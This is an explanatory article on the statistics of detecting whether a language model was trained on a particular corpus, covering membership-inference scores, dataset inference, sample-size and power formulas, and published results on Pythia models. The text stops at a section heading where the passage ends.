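# How many documents it takes to detect that a language model was trained on a corpus

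## What a corpus-level test asks, and why one text is rarely enough

A corpus-level test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether a developer used a particular collection of texts to train a language model. The tester scores many texts and combines the scores into one verdict, because each score is only weak evidence about training. Published figures for how many texts this takes differ widely. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) estimated that thirteen pairs of documents would usually suffice under very favourable conditions, and that a poorer comparison model alone would raise the number to eighty-seven. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) reported that their own method needed a thousand passages.

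### The trace that training leaves

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to the tokens that actually appear. Training makes the training texts more probable by adjusting the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to minimise the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. A text therefore tends to be slightly more probable if it was in the training data. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, a single exposure raised the probability by about two per cent per token.

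Membership inference is the attempt to tell from that rise whether a text was in the training data. A text that was is called a member, and one that was not is a non-member. The idea is older than language models. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (Meeus, Jain and colleagues, 2023) traces it to genetics, where researchers used statistical tests to tell whether one person's DNA was present in a mixture from many people.

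Nobody outside the developer can observe this rise in probability. An outsider can measure only how probable the text is now, and a text can be probable for reasons unrelated to training on it, such as stock phrases or a rigid format. The common scores differ mainly in how they are meant to allow for this. Below, ℓₜ is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the t-th token of a text with T tokens.

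Mean loss, −(1/T) Σ ℓₜ, is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a text, and a low value is treated as a sign that the text was in the training data. Maini and colleagues point out that simple, predictable sequences that were never in the training data can be mistaken for members, because mean loss doesn't adjust for how easy a text is to predict.

The zlib ratio divides the model's loss on a text by the text's length after compression with zlib, a general-purpose compression program. The compressed length measures the text's repetitiveness without using a language model. The ratio is low when the model's loss is lower than that repetitiveness would explain.

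Min-K% is the average of ℓₜ over the least likely K per cent of tokens, with K usually set at 20. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced it on the hypothesis that a text the model wasn't trained on will probably contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and that a text it was trained on will contain fewer.

The reference ratio is (1/T) Σ (ℓₜ − ℓₜʳᵉᶠ), where the second term comes from a reference model that did not train on the text. It is called a ratio because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. The subtraction removes whatever makes the text easy for both models to predict, and it works better the more closely the reference model resembles the target in everything except having trained on the suspect text.

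All of these need the model's token probabilities. Anyone can compute them for a model with downloadable weights, but a company that offers its model only as an online service may not provide them. From here on, every score is signed so that a higher value means "more like a member".

### Deciding about one text

Suppose a newspaper suspects that a developer trained a model on its published articles. Those articles are the suspect set, and comparable articles that the newspaper never released can serve as a held-out set. Suppose also that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that the held-out articles average 0, and that training has raised the average of the published ones to 0.25. The effect size is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, which here is 0.25.

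Take one published and one unpublished article at random. The published one has the higher score 57 per cent of the time. This figure is the AUC, written 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of correct detections against false alarms at every possible threshold.)

To accuse a developer over a single article, the newspaper has to choose a score threshold. If it accepts a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1 per cent, meaning that one non-member in a hundred scores above the threshold, the threshold is 2.33. The true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members that score above the threshold, is then 1.9 per cent. Out of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the test flags 19 members and 10 non-members. It therefore misses 98 per cent of the articles the developer used, and about a third of its accusations are wrong.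 The share of wrong accusations would be higher if members made up less than half of the texts screened.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues for reporting TPR at a low FPR, and not only an average such as AUC. It compares two hypothetical procedures. One identifies a known 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05 per cent of the time about everybody. Both have the same overall accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. Similarly, on an image classifier trained for the paper, a simple loss threshold was right 60 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent of the time among the 1 per cent of images it marked most confidently as members. Even the second kind of procedure can be useful when results are pooled, because a small advantage on every text adds up, but an advantage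 of 0.05 percentage points would take millions of texts.

The invented AUC of 0.57 is, if anything, higher than scores that use no reference model usually achieve. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a large open collection of English text. They found that membership inference attacks barely beat random guessing in most settings. They attributed this to the models making only a few passes over a very large dataset, and to the fuzzy boundary between members and non-members, whose texts overlap.

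Min-K% had looked better in earlier tests by Shi and colleagues, with an average AUC of 0.72, but their members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and their non-members were articles from 2023 or later, so a score could separate the two groups by date alone. A fair test needs members and non-members that differ only in whether the model was trained on them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this by taking a model saved partway through training and comparing texts it had already been trained on with texts that a random shuffle had placed later in the run. Six attacks on five models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, gave AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly above chance.

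Results on newer models are only slightly better. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and quality where possible, and found an average AUC of 0.55 for pretraining text across the methods tested. The best method, the zlib score, reached 0.68 over all stages of training, partly because curated sets of mathematics problems were far easier to detect than any other text. For the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) reports a best average of 0.558.

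### Deciding about a collection

Now suppose the newspaper wants to know only whether the developer used its articles as a whole. It scores 200 published and 200 unpublished articles and compares the two averages. The null hypothesis is that the model was not trained on the published articles, in which case the averages should differ only by chance. With 200 articles on each side, chance moves the difference by about 0.1 in either direction.

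Suppose the newspaper observes a difference of 0.21. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were correct, and here it is 0.018. If the newspaper decided beforehand to report use whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less, it now reports use. That cut-off is also the procedure's false-positive rate. Over many collections that no developer had used, the procedure would wrongly report use for 5 per cent of them. A false positive is now a collection wrongly reported as used, whereas before it was a single article.

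Power is the probability that the test detects use when use did take place. In the example, it is 80 per cent with 200 articles on each side and 20 per cent with 20. The model and the trace in each article are the same in both cases; only the number of articles pooled differs. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, illustrate the same principle with ordinary research. Five studies with p = 0.10 each miss the usual cut-off, but combining them with a standard formula gives p = 0.01.

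The calculation of a p-value assumes that the developer is innocent, so a p-value of 0.018 does not mean that there is a 1.8 per cent chance of innocence. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reviews 55 studies, which show that such misreadings are common even among people with advanced statistical training. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value counts against the entire set of assumptions behind the calculation, so it does not show which one has failed. In a corpus-level test, one of those assumptions is that the suspect and held-out texts were comparable to begin with.

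Whether a text was used and whether a collection was used are therefore separate questions, although the literature often calls both membership inference. Banaei and colleagues conclude that the amounts of evidence they require differ by more than an order of magnitude. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) examined scales from single sentences to collections of documents. By pooling paragraph-level signals, they obtained what they describe as the first successful results on pretrained and fine-tuned language models. Pooling increases power, but a positive verdict on the newspaper's archive is not reliable evidence about any given article in it. If the developer had used only half of the archive, the average difference would shrink by half, and the verdict would not show which half was used.

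### Who needs the answer, and what a negative result is worth

Rights holders are the most obvious users of a corpus-level test. Authors, newspapers and music companies have sued developers, and their complaint is seldom about one paragraph. Maini and colleagues build their method around such a dispute. A writer gathers passages, say a hundred, from books that a model may have trained on, and supplies unpublished drafts for comparison. A trusted third party then obtains the model's loss values, which the writer cannot get, and runs the test. The drafts may not be a fair match for the finished books.

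People who maintain or rely on benchmarks worry that if the questions were in a language model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. A benchmark suits a corpus-level test well because it contains hundreds or thousands of items from one source, and the auditor cares more about the set than about any single question.

Another use of a corpus-level test is to check what developers disclose, or decline to disclose, about their training data. Meeus and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI had released no information about GPT-4's training data, and that Meta had described the data for its first LLaMA model but not for its second. They name regulators, content creators and ordinary users among those who could use a test. If a developer says it left out a certain archive, that is a claim about a collection, so outsiders can use a corpus-level test to check it.

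In that last use, the result may well be "no use detected", which is easy to overrate. Suppose the newspaper had tested only 20 articles on each side. Even if every published article had been in the training data, the test would have come back negative four times out of five. Greenland and colleagues warn against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, and advise looking at the range of effects compatible with the data. If the 20 articles on each side showed a difference of 0.1, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.52 to 0.72, which includes both zero and the 0.25 difference that training produced.

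A negative result is informative only if the test had a good chance of detecting that the corpus was used, and that chance depends on both the number of texts and the effect size. In the newspaper example, the effect size was given, but a real auditor has to estimate it from experiments on models whose training data are known.

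## The arithmetic of sample size

The newspaper's figure of 200 articles on each side comes from a short calculation based on the effect size, the false-positive rate the tester accepts, and the power the tester wants.

Suppose training raises the average score by δ and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. In a sum of n independent scores, the shifts add up to nδ, but the chance deviations partly cancel because some are positive and others negative, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √n·σ. Dividing by n gives an average with a shift of δ and noise of σ/√n. The shift is therefore d√n times as large as the noise, where d = δ/σ is the effect size, and using four times as many texts doubles that ratio.

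### From effect size to number of texts

Matched pairs give the simplest formula. The newspaper pairs each published article with an unpublished one of similar length and subject, subtracts one score from the other, and averages the n differences. Here d is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the developer did not use the articles, the average, in units of its own noise, exceeds 1.645 only 5 per cent of the time, so the newspaper reports use above that value. If the developer did use them, the average centres on d√n. It exceeds 1.645 in 80 per cent of cases when that centre lies 0.842 above the cut-off. Hence

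n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / d² = 6.18 / d²

Banaei and colleagues calculated their figure of thirteen pairs this way, using an effect size of 0.71. They then repeatedly drew thirteen pairs at random from their data, and the test detected use in 81 per cent of the draws.

Without pairs, both averages are noisy, and the test needs 12.37/d² texts in each group, where d is now based on the spread of individual scores. For the newspaper's d of 0.25, that is 198 texts per group. Pairing reduces this number if the scores of paired texts are positively correlated. With a correlation of r, the test needs 12.37(1 − r)/d² pairs, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number.

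Papers on membership inference usually report an AUC instead of an effect size. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the gap between a random member's score and a random non-member's has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, in units of σ. The AUC is the probability that this gap is positive:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Substituting for d gives

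n per group = 6.18 / (Φ⁻¹(AUC))²

The same reasoning gives the AUC for telling the average of m members from the average of m non-members:

AUC_m = Φ(√m · Φ⁻¹(AUC₁))

| AUC for one text | Effect size d | Texts needed per group | AUC for averages of 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.035 | about 9,800 | 0.60 |
| 0.53 | 0.106 | about 1,090 | 0.77 |
| 0.55 | 0.178 | about 390 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.358 | about 97 | 0.99 |

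In this range, the number of texts needed per group is approximately 1/(AUC − 0.5)², so raising the AUC from 0.51 to 0.53 reduces it by a factor of nine. Such a small difference in AUC is also hard to measure. An AUC of 0.53 estimated from 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.505 to 0.555, which corresponds to anything from 320 to 40,000 texts per group.

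Puerto and colleagues observed similar growth and describe it as approximately a square-root relationship. A paragraph-level AUC of 0.51 led to collection-level AUCs between 0.5 and 0.65, and one of 0.53 led to values between 0.6 and 0.9. Under the formula, reaching the upper ends of those ranges would take about 240 and 290 independent paragraphs, respectively.

Published sample sizes do not always refer to 80 per cent power. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a test that uses machine-generated text as the held-out set. The test reached p < 0.05 on most datasets with fewer than 1,000 samples, counting suspect and held-out texts together, and p < 0.01 on all of them with 2,000. But a test whose typical result is exactly p = 0.05 fails to detect training half the time. Reaching 80 per cent power would then take 2.3 times as many texts.

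### Paragraphs from the same document

The formulas count independent scores, and paragraphs from one book are not independent. They share an author, a subject and a style, so if one is unusually easy to predict, the others probably are too. Suppose a document has K paragraphs and the scores of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging them then reduces the noise only as much as averaging

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

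independent paragraphs would. With ρ = 0.2, 20 paragraphs are worth 4.2 independent ones and 100 are worth 4.8. No number of paragraphs is worth more than 1/ρ, which is 5.

A writer with ten books and 100 paragraphs from each therefore has the equivalent of 48 independent paragraphs, not 1,000, which is half of what the test needs at an AUC of 0.60. If the held-out text has the same structure and the tester treats all 1,000 paragraphs as independent, the tester also underestimates the noise by a factor of 4.6, which raises the false-positive rate from the intended 5 per cent to 36 per cent.

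The correlation seems strong in practice. When Puerto and colleagues combined paragraphs into whole documents, the AUC rose only from 0.577 to 0.590 on Wikipedia and from 0.559 to 0.579 on GitHub, and it did not rise on arXiv. By the pooling formula, a whole Wikipedia document was worth about 1.4 paragraphs. When Banaei and colleagues scored the text beyond the first 4,096 tokens of long arXiv papers, the AUC rose by just 0.003. Once each document is a few thousand tokens long, adding more documents helps far more than using longer ones.

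In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) apply the same principle to benchmarks by counting near-duplicates, paraphrases and repeated model answers from one source item as a single observation.

### A small held-out set

The newspaper may have thousands of published articles but few unpublished ones. With m suspect texts and n₀ held-out texts, the effective size of the comparison is

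(1/m + 1/n₀)⁻¹

and this figure has to reach 6.18/d². It is always smaller than the smaller group. For a d of 0.25, the requirement is 99, so with 98 unpublished articles the newspaper cannot reach 80 per cent power however many published ones it adds. With 120 unpublished articles it needs about 560 published ones, and with 200 it needs 196.

Shihab and colleagues reached this limit with Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. They had 250 clean items for comparison and wanted to detect a benchmark when a fifth of it had been in the training data. From the effect sizes in their calibration data, they calculated that mean loss would need 96 suspect items, Min-K% would need 837, and no number would be enough for the zlib score.

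### When the developer used only part of the corpus

Developers filter, deduplicate and sample their data, so a corpus may be only partly in the training set. If the developer used a fraction f of the texts, the average shift falls from δ to fδ, and the required number rises to

n = 6.18 / (f²d²)

for pairs, and to twice that per group without them, with the matching definition of d. Half use requires four times as many documents, and use of one tenth requires a hundred times as many. The newspaper would need nearly 20,000 articles on each side to detect that a developer had used a tenth of its archive. About 2,000 of the published ones would have been in the training data, ten times as many as the test needs when the developer used everything. The unused articles add noise without adding any signal.

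There is little direct evidence on how closely real tests follow the 1/f² rule. *LexiMark* (2025) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on book passages. When all the passages were used in training, bringing the average p-value below 0.05 took 40 records per group for ordinary passages and six for passages watermarked by swapping some words for rarer synonyms. When only 35 per cent of the passages were used, 50 records per group were enough. The rule predicts 327 for ordinary passages and 49 for watermarked ones, so this result fits the rule only if the passages were watermarked, which the paper does not specify.

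In *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), a test for fine-tuned models missed only two of them when training used a random 75 per cent of each dataset. At 50 per cent, it missed some models on every dataset. The paper regards training on a single sample as a case for membership inference on individual texts, not as use of the dataset. A tester has to choose the smallest fraction of a dataset that counts as use before working out how many documents to collect.

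An average is a poor choice when a few texts carry strong signals and the rest carry none. Suppose a model has memorised ten texts out of 10,000, and each scores 5 standard deviations above the ordinary level. The average rises by only 0.005 standard deviations, which is half its standard error and too small to detect. Yet eight or nine of the ten will probably score above 4, while chance alone would produce 0.3 such scores among 10,000 texts. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied a test that uses this difference. It counts the scores above each of many thresholds, compares each count with the number expected by chance, and takes the largest standardised excess. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, proved that higher criticism is optimal for a wide class of such problems, even if the tester doesn't know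 how rare or strong the signals are. It helps little when every used text carries the same weak trace, because no individual text stands out.

### Uneven scores and mixed sources

The conversion from AUC to sample size assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width, but real scores often have extreme values or come from sources with different averages. Banaei and colleagues pooled documents from arXiv, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. A single document gave an AUC of 0.767, from which the formula predicts 0.989 for averages of ten documents and 0.999 for averages of twenty. The measured AUCs were 0.949 and 0.990, which the formula predicts for about five and ten documents.

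An average depends on how far apart the scores lie, but AUC depends only on their order, so extreme scores and gaps between sources add noise to the average that the AUC does not reflect. Calculating d directly, by dividing the mean shift that Banaei and colleagues measured (0.0221) by the standard deviation of their held-out documents (0.0286), gives 0.77. The predictions then become 0.958 and 0.993, close to the measured values. A tester with access to the raw scores should calculate d from them rather than from a published AUC. Comparing each text only with held-out text from its own source also helps, since the AUC for individual sources in this experiment ranged from 0.71 to 0.96.

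### A limit on every possible test

Better scores and better ways of combining them can reduce the number of texts needed, but only up to a point. Shihab and colleagues derived a limit that applies to any test of a benchmark that was only partly used in training.

Take everything the tester observes about one text, whether a score, a list of token probabilities or an answer. Let r be the probability of that observation if the text was in the training data, divided by its probability if the text was not. The separability S is the square root of the average of (r − 1)² over texts that were not in the training data. (Shihab and colleagues write ρ for S and α for the fraction f.) If training leaves no observable trace, r is always 1 and S is 0. For bell-curve scores with a small effect size, S is almost equal to d. With m independent texts, any test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate has a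 power of at most

0.05 + ½√((1 + f²S²)^m − 1)

Detection depends on the product f·S·√m. As this product approaches zero, the best detection rate any test can achieve falls to its false-alarm rate. In the newspaper's case, with an S of 0.25, 200 articles and a tenth of the archive in use, the simple average detects use about 10 per cent of the time, even if the newspaper knows the ordinary level of the scores exactly. Another test might do better, but none can detect use more than 23 per cent of the time, which is too low to be reliable.

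The limit does not apply when a text used in training can produce an observation that an unused text never could, such as the model reciting a long random number from the text. S is then infinite, and one such observation can be enough to show that the model was trained on the corpus.

For a test based on averages, the smallest fraction detectable with 80 per cent power is f = 2.486/(d√m). The table shows, as percentages, the values that Shihab and colleagues calculated.

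| Effect size d | 100 texts | 500 texts | 1,000 texts | 5,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | not detectable | not detectable | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

"Not detectable" means that the power would be below 80 per cent even if the model had been trained on every document. The figures assume that the average score of unused texts is known exactly. If the tester estimates it from a held-out set of the same size, every fraction is 1.4 times as large.

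### Predicting power from calibration data

All of this depends on d, which the tester has to estimate before the test. Shihab and colleagues estimate it from calibration texts whose training status they know. They calculate d for several scores and commit to the score with the largest d before looking at the texts under test. They then run a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "suspect" and "held-out" 199 times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

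The first test of this prediction used six combinations of a model and a corpus. The predicted power closely followed the measured power, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.98, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Much of that agreement comes from easy cases in which power is near 0 or 1. When power was between 0.2 and 0.9, the average error ranged from 0.06 to 0.25. The members and non-members came from different corpora, and a classifier that saw only the text could separate them with an AUC of about 0.95. The experiment therefore supports the arithmetic, given an effect size, but it does not show that training caused the effect.

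A cleaner experiment split one corpus at random and trained small models further on one half, with four copies of each text. Nine of twelve combinations passed the checks for comparable text. In all nine, the normal formula gave too few documents to detect use of a fifth of the texts. The actual power was between 1 and 74 per cent instead of 80, and the formula's number was typically about 0.6 times the number needed.

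Shihab and colleagues attribute the failure to the normal approximation, possibly together with a cautious permutation test, though they did not separate the causes. The effect sizes (d) were very large, between 1.7 and 3.5, so the formula recommended only 14 to 72 texts, too few for irregularities to average out. Part of the shortfall arises because the formula omits the variance added by mixing high and ordinary scores. When a fifth of the texts are used and d is 3, the mixture adds 1.44 to a variance of 1, which alone would reduce the power from 80 to about 70 per cent. When d is 0.25, it adds only 0.01.

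The formula should therefore work better for weak signals and large samples, and another of their experiments suggests the same. They inserted benchmark questions into the training data of a 160-million-parameter model in three separate runs. The formula gave sample sizes of 371, 208 and 301 questions, and the test reached 80 per cent power at 512, 256 and 512. They tried only sizes that doubled at each step, so the true requirements may have been lower.

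For small samples, they use simulation. They draw scores of used and unused texts from the calibration data in the assumed proportion, run the actual permutation test on the simulated collection, and repeat this with larger collections until the test detects use often enough. They then check the resulting number on calibration texts they had set aside. This gave a usable number in eight of the nine combinations, with a measured power between 78.5 and 92 per cent. In the ninth, the simulation never reached the target, so it gave no number. For that combination, the normal formula had given 22 texts, which had a power of 1 per cent.

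The approach needs matched texts that the model did and did not train on, which outsiders rarely have for a closed model. Shihab and colleagues have also not yet tried the approach on a modern model.

### What to report with a negative result

A test's minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that it would detect with a chosen power. At 80 per cent power and a one-sided 5 per cent false-positive rate, it is

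2.487 · √(1/m + 1/n₀)

in standard deviations of the score. Dividing by d converts it into the smallest detectable fraction of the corpus.

Suppose the newspaper tests 2,000 published and 2,000 unpublished articles and finds no significant difference. The minimum detectable effect is 0.079 standard deviations. If training raises an article's score by 0.25 standard deviations, that effect corresponds to use of 31 per cent of the archive (0.079 divided by 0.25). The newspaper can report that, under that assumption, its test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting use of 31 per cent of the archive, and a better chance for larger shares. The earlier test, with 200 articles on each side, would have had the same chance only if the developer had used almost the whole archive.

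The newspaper should calculate power before the test, from calibration data. Power calculated afterwards from the observed difference adds no information beyond the p-value. After the test, the newspaper can report a confidence limit instead. If the observed difference is 0.01, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is 0.062. If d is 0.25, that limit corresponds to use of 25 per cent of the archive, and larger shares are hard to reconcile with the data.

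Missed detections are common enough to make such statements worthwhile. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied three detection methods to 25 models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. The method of Maini and colleagues, for example, failed to detect training on Common Crawl web text in all four Pythia models tested. At the 10 per cent cut-off Zarzecki and colleagues used, even a test with 1,000 texts on each side has 80 per cent power only if the combined score has an AUC of at least 0.527. Scores without a reference model often do worse than that on pretraining text, so "no use detected" was a likely outcome whether or not the text had been in the training data.

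The weakest part of any such statement is usually d. On Pythia-1.4b, Shihab and colleagues estimated an effect size for mean loss of 1.50 from one half of their data and 0.86 from the other, and the smaller estimate requires three times as many texts. A tester who cannot calibrate d should give the smallest detectable fraction for several plausible values of d. With the newspaper's 2,000 articles on each side, that fraction is 31 per cent if d is 0.25 and 79 per cent if d is 0.10.

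## From paragraph scores to a verdict on a collection

The calculations so far use one score per text, but a tester can choose from dozens, and a score that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Maini and colleagues tested a score that compares how predictable a text is with how predictable slightly altered copies of it are. Its AUC was 0.70 on philosophy papers from the Pile and 0.32 on medical abstracts. Their procedure, LLM dataset inference, therefore computes many scores and uses some of the disputed texts to estimate a weight for each.

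### Dataset inference, step by step

The tester starts with a suspect set and a held-out set and does the following.

1. Split each set at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Compute 52 scores for every text. Some are familiar, such as mean loss, the zlib ratio and Min-K% at several values of K. Others compare the text with copies that contain extra white space, synonyms, typing errors, deletions or changed capitals. Another group compares the model with four reference models, whose makers trained them on freely licensed or machine-generated text instead of general web pages. Many of the 52 overlap.
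3. Put the scores on a common scale, and replace the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of each score's values with its mean.
4. Fit a linear regression on the A halves, with the label 0 for suspect texts and 1 for held-out texts. The result is a weight for each score.
5. Use these weights to give every text in the B halves a single value, and drop the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of those values.
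6. Run a one-sided t-test on what remains. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its estimated noise. "One-sided" means that only a difference in the direction expected from training counts, which here is a lower average for the suspect texts.
7. Repeat with ten different random splits and combine the ten p-values.

The labels in step 4 record which set a text came from, not whether the model trained on it, so the tester needs no texts that are known to be members. If the developer never used the published articles, the regression has no membership signal to learn, and its weights should not help tell the B halves apart. But the regression will use any other difference between the sets. If the unpublished articles are rougher drafts, it can learn to recognise rough drafts. The suspect and held-out texts must therefore come from the same distribution. The procedure also requires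 access to the model's loss and a held-out set that the developer could not have seen. The machine-generated held-out texts in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* need a further correction for the difference in likelihood between real and generated text.

The split into A and B prevents overfitting from being mistaken for evidence of training. If the 52 scores were independent noise, a regression fitted to 1,000 texts on each side would still find weights that separated those texts by about a third of a standard deviation, and a t-test on the same texts would give a p-value of around 10⁻¹³. The separation would disappear on fresh texts.

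Estimating so many weights also weakens the test when the signal is real. If the best possible weighting had an effect size of 0.25, 52 independent weights estimated from 1,000 texts on each side would achieve only about 0.15, and the final test would need 2.7 times as many texts. Ten weights would achieve about 0.22. The loss is smaller when scores overlap, as many of these do.

Steps 3 and 5 stop a few extreme texts from dominating the weights or the averages. But if a model has memorised a handful of articles and retained almost nothing of the rest, these steps also discard the most informative texts. Dropping extremes also makes the t-test's p-values slightly too small, because it reduces the measured spread without making the average any less variable. If the scores follow a bell curve, a test designed for a 10 per cent false-positive rate has a rate of about 13 per cent in a single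 split.

The last step more than compensates for that. The combined p-value is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

which is never smaller than the largest of the ten. Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, and ten of 0.05 combine to 0.40. Some such caution is necessary, since the ten splits reuse the same texts and do not amount to ten experiments.

### Results on the Pile

The Pile has separate training and validation sets, and the Pythia models trained only on the first, so Maini and colleagues knew which texts the models had trained on. With the 12-billion-parameter model and 1,000 texts, the p-value was below 0.001 on 19 of the 20 subsets they tested, and 0.01 on the other, which contains biomedical papers from PubMed Central. About 100 texts were enough to detect training on more than half of the subsets. Fitting the weights before the final test took another 1,000 examples, and both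 the fitting and the test need held-out texts as well as suspect ones.

"Enough" here means a p-value below 0.1, a lenient threshold that is twice the newspaper's. At 80 per cent power, a threshold of 0.01 requires 2.2 times as many documents as 0.1, and 0.001 requires 3.4 times as many as 0.1.

The combining formula makes the 0.1 threshold stricter than it looks. The combined value falls below 0.1 only if the ten p-values average about 0.01 or less. Twice the average of several valid p-values is also a valid p-value, so the false-positive rate would be at most about 2 per cent, or a little more because of the trimming. This bound holds only if the suspect and held-out texts are comparable.

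To look for false positives, Maini and colleagues split the validation texts of each subset into two sets of 500 and treated one as the suspect set. The p-value was at least 0.98 for 19 subsets and 0.58 for arXiv, so the test produced no false positives. These p-values are less reassuring than they look, because the formula combines ten p-values of 0.5 into 0.999. A combined value of 0.58 requires ten p-values that average at most 0.083. Finding no false positives in 20 tests is also compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent. And since both sets came from the validation data, the check could not reveal any difference between training and validation texts.

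The treatment of outliers also affected the results. Maini and colleagues compared six versions, three of which produced a total of four false positives, on patents and on Books3, a collection of pirated books. They chose a version that had produced none on these 20 subsets, so its lack of false positives partly reflects that choice.

Many of the p-values for real training data were around 10⁻³⁰ or lower. With 1,000 texts on each side, a p-value that small requires a combined score with an AUC of about 0.64, but most of the individual scores had AUCs close to 0.5. Either the weighted combination extracted far more information than any single score could, or the training and validation texts differed in some other way. The AUC of 0.32 on medical abstracts points towards the second explanation. It means that the training texts looked less predictable relative to their altered copies than the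 validation texts did, when training should have the opposite effect. A regression can still use such a score to separate the two sets by giving it a negative weight.

### Four scales of text

Meeus and colleagues had already tried to reach verdicts on whole documents. They adjusted each token's probability for how common the token is, summarised the results for each document, and trained a classifier on the summaries. The AUC was 0.856 for books and 0.678 for arXiv papers, compared with at most 0.57 when they pooled standard scores over whole documents. They later added a footnote saying that a distribution shift between members and non-members, rather than memorisation, might explain the classifier's results.

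Puerto and colleagues took members and non-members from the same sources within the Pile and measured how the AUC changed with the amount of text. Their smallest unit is a sentence, which averages 43 tokens on arXiv. They define a paragraph as a block of up to 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, short enough for the model to process at once. A document averages 14,222 tokens on arXiv, and a collection is a set of 10 to 500 documents.

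The method adapts dataset inference. It computes ten scores for each paragraph: perplexity (a rescaled form of mean loss), perplexity after converting the text to lower case, the zlib score, and Min-K% at seven values of K. A linear model, trained on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, combines the ten scores into one. The newspaper could not train the model this way because it doesn't know whether the developer used any of its articles.

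The next step compares the K paragraphs under test with K paragraphs from known non-members. For collections, the result is the t-score:

t-score = (μ − μ₀) / √(s² + s₀²)

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores under test, and μ₀ and s₀ are those of the non-members. Despite its name, the statistic lacks the factor of √K in an ordinary t-statistic. Adding paragraphs makes it vary less without making it larger on average, so member and non-member collections overlap less.

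For single documents, which usually have fewer than 30 paragraphs, Puerto and colleagues use the U-score. They rank all 2K paragraphs and negate the sum of the ranks of the K paragraphs under test. If rank 1 goes to the paragraph most like a member, a higher U-score suggests training. Ranks limit the influence of extreme values, but their sum depends on K, so U-scores are directly comparable only between documents with the same number of paragraphs. On collections, the U-score usually did slightly better than the t-score, for example 0.951 against 0.943 on arXiv, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

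Measuring an AUC for collections takes many collections, and the Pile has too few non-members to supply them. arXiv has about 4,800 non-member documents, enough for only 48 separate collections of 100. Puerto and colleagues therefore used bootstrapping, randomly drawing 1,000 member collections and 1,000 non-member collections that could share documents.

The table gives their AUCs for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, with the standard deviation over five runs.

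| Scale | arXiv | Wikipedia | HackerNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 ± 0.003 | 0.507 ± 0.004 | 0.500 ± 0.003 |
| Paragraph | 0.528 ± 0.004 | 0.523 ± 0.013 | 0.511 ± 0.015 |
| Document | 0.697 ± 0.060 | 0.560 ± 0.011 | 0.513 ± 0.040 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 ± 0.025 | 0.844 ± 0.132 | 0.709 ± 0.340 |

Only arXiv gave a high and stable result. Results on HackerNews, a discussion site, varied so much between runs that the average AUC of 0.709 is not very informative. Pooling 500 documents barely helped on other sources. The AUC was 0.497 on code from GitHub, 0.550 on Common Crawl web pages and 0.551 on court opinions from FreeLaw, with standard deviations of about 0.09 to 0.13.

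These failures are hard to reconcile with the 2024 results, in which dataset inference detected the same three subsets with p-values below 0.001. Maini and colleagues used a larger model and 52 scores instead of ten, which could explain some of the difference. An unnoticed mismatch between training and validation texts could also explain some of it, because a regression on 52 scores can pick up such a mismatch in more ways. Zarzecki and colleagues could not detect Common Crawl with this method in any of four Pythia models.

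### Why small differences compound

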